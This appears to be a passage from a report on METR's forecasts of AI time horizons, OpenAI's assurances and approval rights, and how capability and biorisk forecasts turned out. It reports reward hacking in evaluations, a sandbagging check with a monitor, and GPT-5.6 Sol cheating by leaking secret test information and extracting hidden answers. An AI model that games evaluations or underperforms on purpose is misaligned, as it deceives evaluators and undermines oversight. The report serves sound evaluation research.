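1. METR ran the model on its tasks and fitted the curve. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes.
2. It compared this result with the earlier trend. The result lay between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling times, so METR saw no sign of a break.
3. It resampled its data, drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random with repeats. Each resample gave a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years.
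4. It moved the starting date back 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use for that long.
5. It extended each resample's trend into the future and, for each date, took the 97.5th percentile of the results. For April 2026, that was 13 hours 25 minutes.
6. It considered other ways of extending the trend, and judged that most of them would give an upper bound below 20 hours. It used 20 hours as its ceiling.

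METR had to estimate the horizon and the growth rate together because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike. If the tasks make the estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon too high, they probably do the same for GPT-5, so the growth between the two models is known more precisely than either horizon.

The choice of 60 days affects the forecast because, if the horizon doubles every four months, an extra two months multiplies the forecast by 1.4. METR chose this number before OpenAI told it anything about unreleased models. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information, which readers can't check, and METR said this made it more confident in the 20-hour ceiling.

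April was about five months away, and adding the 60 days makes seven. In a simplified calculation with a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, over those seven months. METR's stated period of six months would run to mid-May, which makes eight months with the 60 days added.

| Doubling time | Starting horizon | April 2026 (7 months of growth) | Mid-May 2026 (8 months of growth) |
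|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2h42m (central estimate) | About 5 hours | About 6 hours |
| 7 months | 5h50m (upper end) | About 12 hours | About 13 hours |
| 4 months | 2h42m (central estimate) | About 9 hours | About 11 hours |
| 4 months | 5h50m (upper end) | About 20 hours | About 23 hours |

Only one resample in forty went above METR's ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes, so hardly any can have combined a starting point as high as the last row's with growth as fast. This is why the ceiling is lower than that row's 20 hours. Still, the ceiling was not unreasonably high. If the model's true horizon was at the top of METR's interval and the four-month rate held, OpenAI's models would pass 20 hours before the six months were over.

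The resampling covers the luck of which tasks METR had and some uncertainty about past growth, but it assumes that the exponential trend continues. The 97.5th percentile therefore doesn't mean that METR was 97.5% sure, and METR called it a "within-model" upper bound. METR had also been making such projections for only about eight months, and the next few releases would be an early test of the method.

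The forecast also addresses a different question from METR's 2024 GPT-4 experiment. It covers everything OpenAI might do in six months, including larger training runs, better algorithms and more post-training, and can't separate their effects. It therefore doesn't estimate how much capability a thief could add to stolen weights of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its advantage is that the trend already includes the gains from earlier post-training, such as the training that produced the reasoning models, so nobody has to guess how the gains from separate techniques combine.

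### Why METR thought 20 hours was safe

A 50% time horizon of 20 hours is worrying only if an agent with that horizon could automate AI research or survive on its own. METR had no measurement linking the horizon to either ability, so it argued from what such an agent would still get wrong. The agent would fail at least half the time at tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game after only playing it. METR also expected the 80% horizon to remain about four times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the agent would still fail more than a fifth of the time on many day-long tasks.

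METR reasoned that AI would speed up researchers tenfold only if it did nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. Reviewing, understanding and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time a person would have needed to write it, at least in some areas. If the review takes 20%, the work can't go more than five times as fast, even if the AI writes its code instantly. An unreliable agent's code needs a lot of review, so a large speed-up requires reliability as well as a long time horizon. But the limit disappears if a company stops reviewing most of the code or lets other AI systems review it, so METR's argument is partly a prediction about how OpenAI would choose to work.

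Independent replication would need even more reliability, because an agent would have to earn money and keep its servers running while hiding from the police and companies' fraud departments. METR judged such replication very unlikely within the six months.

METR's other argument was that agents do worse in real work than in tests. In a randomised trial it ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an agent, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. Other agents, which could solve hour-long programming problems, made catastrophic mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a party.

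This evidence supports treating a benchmark horizon as an upper bound on practical ability, but all of it came from weaker models. Models do better on benchmarks than in practice partly because developers can most easily train them on tasks that a program can score. If developers learned to train models on messier work, real-world ability could catch up with the test results even if the horizon stayed the same. The trial is also more relevant to AI research than to replication, since it measured how much tools help a programmer rather than what an agent can do alone.

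In their paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as a horizon at which they could not rule out a transformation of society or catastrophic harm. Reaching it from 20 hours would take about three doublings, which is a year if the horizon doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. They did not claim that everything below a month was safe, so this is only a loose guide to how far 20 hours might be from danger. But it suggests that METR's conclusion could have held even if the forecast had been moderately wrong, provided that growth did not suddenly speed up.

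### What METR took on OpenAI's word

METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of questions about the model and the company that it had first used for GPT-5. METR published a summary of the answers, which it had not verified but assumed to be true in its assessment. The last column below sets out what could follow if the answers were false.

| Subject | What OpenAI told METR | What could follow if it were wrong |
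|---|---|---|
| Training | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The horizon is too low, or the written reasoning looks innocent when the model's aims are not. |
| Expected ability | METR's results fit the growth in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning harder to monitor than METR assumed. | METR has missed a break in the trend. |
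| Other evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | OpenAI's staff can already get much more out of the model than METR did. |
| Internal use | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight. | The model has easy opportunities to tamper with evidence or security. |
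| The 20-hour ceiling | OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions. | The forecast starts from the wrong date or uses too slow a rate. |

OpenAI's answer about elicitation had changed since August. For GPT-5, OpenAI had told METR that no known technique or internal tool drastically improved performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the published summary, OpenAI had shared any that did. This leaves open the possibility that such techniques existed, in which case METR would still have needed time to use them.

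OpenAI's assurances are more useful than general promises of good conduct because they are specific enough for a former employee or a later document to contradict, and because METR could not have obtained most of the information by testing the model. But OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and even staff who answered honestly could only report what they knew, which did not include techniques that OpenAI's researchers had not yet discovered.

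METR's forecast also assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs or unusually large increases in computing power. METR said it could not rule these out, but gave no probability for them. An evaluator needs to know a company's research plans to estimate that probability, and METR hoped to use such plans in future assessments. This is a serious limitation, because the forecast covered only what would happen if nothing unusual occurred, and an unusual event was the main thing that could have made OpenAI's leaders wrong.

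### Was the starting point too low?

An error in the initial horizon estimate changes the forecast by the same factor. If the true horizon was twice as long as METR estimated and the growth rate stays the same, the April figure also doubles, to nearly 27 hours. METR therefore looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model.

Some of METR's tasks were faulty because they assumed tools that the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. When METR removed seven doubtful tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. This procedure favours the model, because METR had looked for faults only in failed attempts. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so the faults had not hidden any progress between the two models.

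METR's monitor flagged 27 of the model's 385 runs as possible reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Human reviewers confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. Counting them as successes would have made the time horizon about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's choice is reasonable because an unsupervised agent that cheats has not done the work, though cheating may sometimes require considerable skill.

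The following table scales METR's April figure in proportion to each horizon. This is a rough check that leaves the growth rates unchanged.

| How METR scored the tasks | 50% horizon | April 2026 figure, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 2h42m | 13h25m |
| Without the seven doubtful tasks | 3h28m | About 17 hours |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3h50m | About 19 hours |
| Both changes | About 5h15m | About 26 hours |

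The forecast exceeds the ceiling only if both changes are made. METR wrote that even 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning. That was fair for the model it had tested, but the margin was thinner for models six months later.

METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than METR had used in any earlier evaluation and 64 times the limit in its GPT-4 experiment. Going beyond 5 million tokens improved results only modestly, so the token budget probably didn't limit the model's performance on these tasks.

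The evidence on scaffolds is less reassuring. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which gave a horizon of less than an hour, and a simple scaffold with compaction, which also seemed worse than METR's usual one. But METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and it had put much less work into the one with compaction. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that METR might not have made full use of compaction. Irregular, which tested the model's hacking, had too little time to experiment extensively with compaction and found the model about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, which let the model work through as many as ten context windows, it did clearly better than GPT-5. The challenges differed, so compaction may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, OpenAI's internal safety advisers recommended continuing to make sure outside testers could sufficiently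 elicit the model's abilities.

METR was less able to account for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. It thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some of them from an earlier version, and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. It also ran a monitor on 51 of these transcripts, which raised seven alarms, all false. In earlier work, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. METR called its evidence weak and relied more on the results matching other benchmarks, OpenAI's expectations and the trend, because a model that held back would have had to do so consistently across all of them.

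METR also had hardly any tasks as long as the horizon it was forecasting. It tried the model on two projects that it estimated would take a programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game. The model and an earlier version of it failed all ten of their combined attempts, as GPT-5 had. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% horizon of about 30 minutes imply a success rate of about 16% on 20-hour tasks. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six.

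To find how long a horizon its tasks could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Such an agent would be unrealistically lucky, and its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the doubtful tasks. The forecast for April was already near the limit of what METR could test, and it soon urgently needed longer tasks.

### Two weeks of testing and OpenAI's right of approval

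METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with three for GPT-5. It received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist, and the next day it told METR that the second version was final. On 12 November, it told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that the evaluations should ideally be rerun. METR gave OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

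According to METR, a time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs can in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. METR collected the published results for the final version after the notice about the bug. It had to repeat the evaluation work in a hurry, which helps explain why the comparison of scaffolds remained incomplete.

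METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not regard the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR was free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, so after the release it could have published the horizon, but perhaps not the 20-hour ceiling or anything else that relied on OpenAI's answers.

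OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) on 19 November, the day METR added the new model to its public list of horizons. The contract excerpts it includes require written approval before publication. They treat as confidential the terms of the agreement and any output of a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gives it more room to object than the understanding METR described. It offers all outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that this never depends on the results.

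METR had already removed material from an earlier review at OpenAI's request. In October 2025, METR (2025) published its comments on how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, for dangerous abilities after malicious fine-tuning. The comments originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to a request for clear risk thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the comparison and disclosed the edit. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence for judging OpenAI's response.

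OpenAI's right of approval matters most for findings it would dislike. METR's two forecasts were favourable, so their publication is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have approved an unfavourable one. If METR had concluded from confidential plans that OpenAI's models would become dangerous by April, it could have warned OpenAI, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to warn anyone else.

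## How the outside forecasts turned out (2025 to 2026)

The OpenAI models that METR tested and scored in its usual way stayed below METR's projected maximum. In November 2025, METR projected that the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models would be below 13 hours 25 minutes in April 2026, with 20 hours as the outer limit. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public list on 10 April. The model's horizon was about 5.7 hours, according to Smith in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. That article is labelled as AI-generated and reports METR's figures second hand. METR had also added GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Both must have been below the projected maximum, because the longest horizon METR had measured for any company's model as of March was 11 hours 59 minutes.

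GPT-5.4's result is also close to the trend's prediction. Five months of growth from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes gives 4.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 6.4 hours if it doubles every four.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added on 20 February, held the record of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, so an Anthropic model could not disprove it. But Opus 4.6 was less than an hour and a half below the forecast's ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes, with two months of the forecast period left. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. This suggests that the field had probably passed the ceiling by then.

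Even OpenAI's record is incomplete, because METR had published no horizon for the newer GPT-5.5 when it updated its list in May. The forecast also covered models that OpenAI was using internally, and METR assumed that internal use could begin 60 days before release. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and 60 days before that is 27 April, so that model arguably belongs in the test. METR (2026) put its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours would likewise have been about 13 hours if METR had accepted runs in which the model exploited the test's code.

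### A change of tasks halfway through

METR made the forecast on one set of tasks and measured the outcome on another, which it introduced in January and describes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). To make the new set, METR revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15. The additions and removals raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

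Most recent models had longer horizons on the new set. GPT-5's rose by 55%, o3's by 29% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If the ceiling had risen by the same percentages, it would have been between 15 and 21 hours. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by making the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, so a fair ceiling on the new scale could be from 12 to 21 hours. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours is well below that range, but Claude Opus 4.6's was at its lower edge.

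The horizon estimates are also very uncertain. METR (2026) notes that the choice of tasks alone often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The new task set narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 2–21 hours to 3–12 hours. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the tasks whose details are public are excluded. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of public problems in AI research engineering. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the results were probably genuine.

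The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its score. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, which made it cross 50% at a longer task length. No tasks were longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to correct this.

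### What a kept ceiling proves

A well-calibrated ceiling at the 97.5th percentile holds 39 times out of 40, but a much worse forecaster's ceiling would usually hold too. Suppose someone thinks METR's ceilings are equally likely to hold 97.5% of the time or only 80% of the time. After one success, the probability that the 97.5% rate is correct rises from 50% to 55%. Ten independent successes would raise it to 88%. A failure on the first test would have lowered it from 50% to 11%, so that test could have reduced confidence in METR's method far more than it could have increased it.

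A forecaster can also avoid being wrong by setting a very high ceiling, but METR's was low enough that Opus 4.6 nearly reached it. GPT-5.4's closeness to the central trend is better evidence for METR's method than its staying below the ceiling. However, the forecast applied only if there was no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. If OpenAI's model had exceeded the forecast, METR could have said that this condition had failed.

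METR had also expected agents to keep failing more than half the time at tasks of over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game from playing it. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR reported that agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that the results were easy to check. These projects included recreating complex programs without seeing their source code, which is much like rebuilding the Flash game. Agents remained much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth. A forecast of the average time horizon can therefore be roughly right even when the forecast for a particular kind of long task is badly wrong.

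### The virology test

A panel of specialists had made a much larger error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The institute asked them for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about practical laboratory problems.

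Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so as of April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast. A second capability in the study, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, had probably also arrived.

Part of this error came from misjudging what models could already do. The participants didn't know how well existing models would do against a team of virologists, because nobody had yet made that comparison. Forecasters who underestimate current ability will predict too late a date for reaching a threshold, even if they estimate the rate of progress correctly. Evaluators can prevent this by running the test before asking for the forecast.

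The median expert in the study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. So even forecasters who misjudged the date expected these safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

A later survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which only 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. The table compares their median predictions with the actual results.

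| Group | Success with the internet only | Success with AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. This survey covered how much models help users rather than what models can do themselves, so this error is compatible with the earlier one. People who know laboratory work had underestimated how soon a model would match them at answering questions about it, and they overestimated how much such a model would help a beginner do it.

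The later panel's forecast also casts doubt on the first panel's conditional estimate of 1.5%. Before learning the trial's results, the later panel gave a median of 0.3% for a similar disaster in 2028. AI had already passed the virology test by then, so the median should have been several times higher if the first panel's estimate was a good guide. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members and the second also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. But it suggests that AI matching the virologists alarmed people less than the first panel had expected. After seeing the trial's results, the second panel lowered its median to 0.2%.

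### Separate forecasts for low and high elicitation

Neither METR nor the biology panel separated the effects of better models and better elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) came closer by making one forecast for agents in a simple scaffold and another for the best agents anyone could build. It covers SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Cybench (40 professional-level hacking challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering).

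The method has two steps. The first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. The best models' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time, so for a release date x the predicted rating is

z = cx + d.

The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(ez + f)).

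The constants c, d, e and f come from fitting the two curves to existing models (the other e is the usual mathematical constant). Release dates are public, so the method works even for companies that keep their training compute secret, as most now do.

Pimpale and colleagues tested this approach on 38 older models by fitting the curves to earlier releases and predicting the scores of later ones. Its typical error on the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. But some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

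For the low-elicitation forecast, the forecasters ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best published results. The two forecasts for software repairs started far apart, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the repairs in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, obtained without much elicitation, so they made a single forecast.

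| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation reaches 90% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

On software repairs, the best score was about 75% in August 2025, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The high forecast overshot by about 6 points, which is within the method's usual error. The S-curve may have contributed, because its upper limit was 100% and flawed tasks often make the highest achievable score lower.

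The low forecast was probably much too low. Scoring it properly would require running the same simple scaffold on the models of January 2026. But even if that scaffold had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 20 points, it would still have been about 61%. The UK's AI Security Institute had found by December 2025 that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds on this benchmark had shrunk, and METR found little difference among competent scaffolds in its 2026 comparisons.

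Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts implied that better elicitation would still add 33 points to scores on software repairs in January 2026. The real gain was almost certainly smaller, probably because developers had trained their models to do much of what scaffolds once did for them. Adding 33 points to the predicted low score would have come close to the right total, but only because the forecasts underestimated the low score and overestimated the gain. Adding 33 points to a new model's measured score in a simple scaffold could have given a result that was far too high.

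Cybench scores, by contrast, appear to have risen faster than the central forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the benchmark's maximum in April 2026. If that means at least 90%, it came eight months before Pimpale and colleagues' central date and at the start of their interval. They had noticed that their low and high forecasts for Cybench were close together, and suspected that people had put far less work into elicitation for hacking than for software repairs. A small measured elicitation gap may therefore only reflect a lack of effort.

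The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, the experts' baseline, around December 2026. The interval for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result would have been compatible with it. METR's later success rates for Opus 4.6 on some of these tasks use a different scale.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted the forecasts mostly to models that improved through larger initial training runs. Reasoning models such as o1 had only just appeared.

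### Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking trend

METR's six-month forecast had excluded trend breaks, but one occurred in hacking before the six months were over. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the roughly straight trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

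The lead is in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Much of the lead came from newer, harder benchmarks and from simulated attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks and a more ordinary improvement on single challenges.

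Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms.

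Analysts also disagree about whether the jump went beyond hacking. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that one analyst found the model was above Anthropic's own trend in general capability but not above the trend for all companies, because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI and narrowly overtook it. Another researcher questioned whether that analysis was meaningful.

A lead of seven months could have been enough to break METR's forecast, depending on how fast the horizon was growing. With the 60-day allowance included, the central projections for April were about 5 hours for a seven-month doubling time and 9 hours for a four-month one. A model seven months ahead of those trends would have had a horizon of about 11 or 31 hours. The first figure is below METR's ceiling, but the second is above both of its limits. (The calculation is only illustrative, because Epoch AI's index doesn't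 measure time horizons.)

Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic released in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so the later work on the model added the equivalent of roughly four months of the industry's progress. Epoch AI does not say what that work consisted of. Outside evaluators most want to forecast large gains between the version they test and the version people use, and this seems to be one. METR also measured its horizon for Mythos Preview on an early version.

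### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

A forecast that is too low does less harm if testers quickly notice that a model has crossed the threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how a shortage of money affects the time this takes.

1. The time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, and evaluators test them every three months from 2025 to 2030.
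2. A task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to run. METR's data showed roughly this pattern.
3. A full evaluation includes tasks ranging from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time.
4. Evaluators who can't afford the full set drop the hardest tasks first.
5. They raise the alarm when their estimate passes a threshold, which Bova set at a horizon of roughly two weeks.

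The longest tasks cost the most, so a budget cut mainly removes the tasks that matter for a high threshold. If the tasks span a wide range of lengths, a team with a quarter of the money can afford tasks only about a quarter as long.

The effect depends on how the team turns results into an estimate. Bova compared METR's fitted curve with the more common practice of adding up success rates, with harder tasks weighted more. Suppose there are four levels of task, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a score of 7 triggers the alarm. A model that solves everything on the first three levels and half of the fourth scores 8. If the evaluators' budget doesn't cover the fourth level, the same model scores 6, and no model can score higher. In Bova's simulation, teams with small budgets that used weighted scores noticed late or never that a model had crossed the threshold.

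METR's method showed no such delay. It extends the curve from results on shorter tasks, so it can estimate a horizon longer than any task the team had the budget to run. But Bova's simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve the method fits, and real models don't. METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon changed by three hours when METR altered only the model's results on short tasks. The simulation gives good reason not to treat a score from a reduced test as a score from the full one, but weaker reason to think a fitted curve can replace the missing tasks.

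Progress has been faster than Bova assumed, so delays also hide more of it. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 35% during a three-month delay. On METR's new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which means growth of about 62% over the same delay.

### What the errors have in common

Most of these forecasts were about models that did not exist yet. The table includes Anthropic's 2024 forecast for Claude 3 Opus, the only one about what further work would add to a particular model.

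| Forecast | Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The same model after three months of better elicitation | 30%, 30% and 5% chances of crossing warning lines | Unscored |
| Forecasting Research Institute | New models | Match the best virology team after 2030 | Matched by April 2025 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, software repairs | New models with the best scaffolds | 87% in January 2026 | About 81% |
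| Pimpale and colleagues, hacking | New models with the best scaffolds | 90% in December 2026 | Near the maximum in April 2026 |
| METR | New OpenAI models | Horizon below 13h25m in April 2026 | About 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 |
| Parry and colleagues | Novices using existing models | 27% finish the laboratory tasks | 5.2% |

There is still no scored public forecast of how much further post-training would improve a fixed model, which is what a developer needs to know if someone steals its weights. Pimpale and colleagues' two curves come closest, but they compare different levels of elicitation on future models.

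The two forecasts that clearly predicted too slow a pace, for virology and hacking, were both about test scores, and the forecasters had seen little of what reasoning models could do. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's horizons sped up by about 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, a post-training technique. A forecaster who relied on the older trend would have missed much of what post-training was about to add. METR made its forecast later, when its data included a year of the faster growth.

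Forecasters underestimated test scores in virology and hacking but overestimated practical results for novices, at least in the laboratory trial. An evaluator therefore can't correct for past errors by raising every forecast, because that would have made the prediction for novices even worse.

Several of the tests also ran out of difficult tasks at about the time the forecasts came due. Scores on Cybench were near the maximum, and METR no longer trusted its measurements above 16 hours. If METR had repeated its November method in May 2026, the new ceiling would probably have been higher than its tasks could measure.

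## When tests could no longer set an upper limit (2026)

Testers learn the upper limit of a model's ability from the tasks it fails. In 2025, METR still had at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed. When a model completes nearly every task, testers learn only that its limit lies beyond their hardest tasks. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its new task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

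The time horizons became less precise as a result. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had been nearly five times the lower end. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 12. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, horizons take about 16 months to grow that much. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task set had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for these were more often guesses, and that the best models were close to the maximum score. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

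### No ceiling for Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, METR tried to get a quick upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by using only difficult tasks. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some focused on research and development. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had completed. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

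These weaknesses did not set an upper limit, because a model that sometimes fails a task can succeed at other times. METR wrote that it would need to develop additional hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Developing them is slow when each might take a person weeks to complete, because somebody has to write the task, check that it can be done and ideally time people doing it.

METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

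### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

METR had a different problem later that month when it began a full time-horizon evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

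METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and considered none of the results a robust measurement. An invented example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a model completes 90% of a set of one-hour tasks. It also attempts five 16-hour tasks once each, completing two honestly, cheating on two and failing one.

With only two task lengths, METR's curve passes exactly through both success rates. The curve is ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t), where p is the success rate and t is the task length in hours. The model succeeds on 90% of the one-hour tasks, where log₂(t) is 0, so a = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds on 40% of the 16-hour tasks, so the left side is ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.405. Sixteen hours is four doublings of one hour, so b = (2.197 + 0.405) / 4, or 0.651. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), or about 10 hours. The table also gives the results for the other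 two ways of counting, next to METR's real figures.

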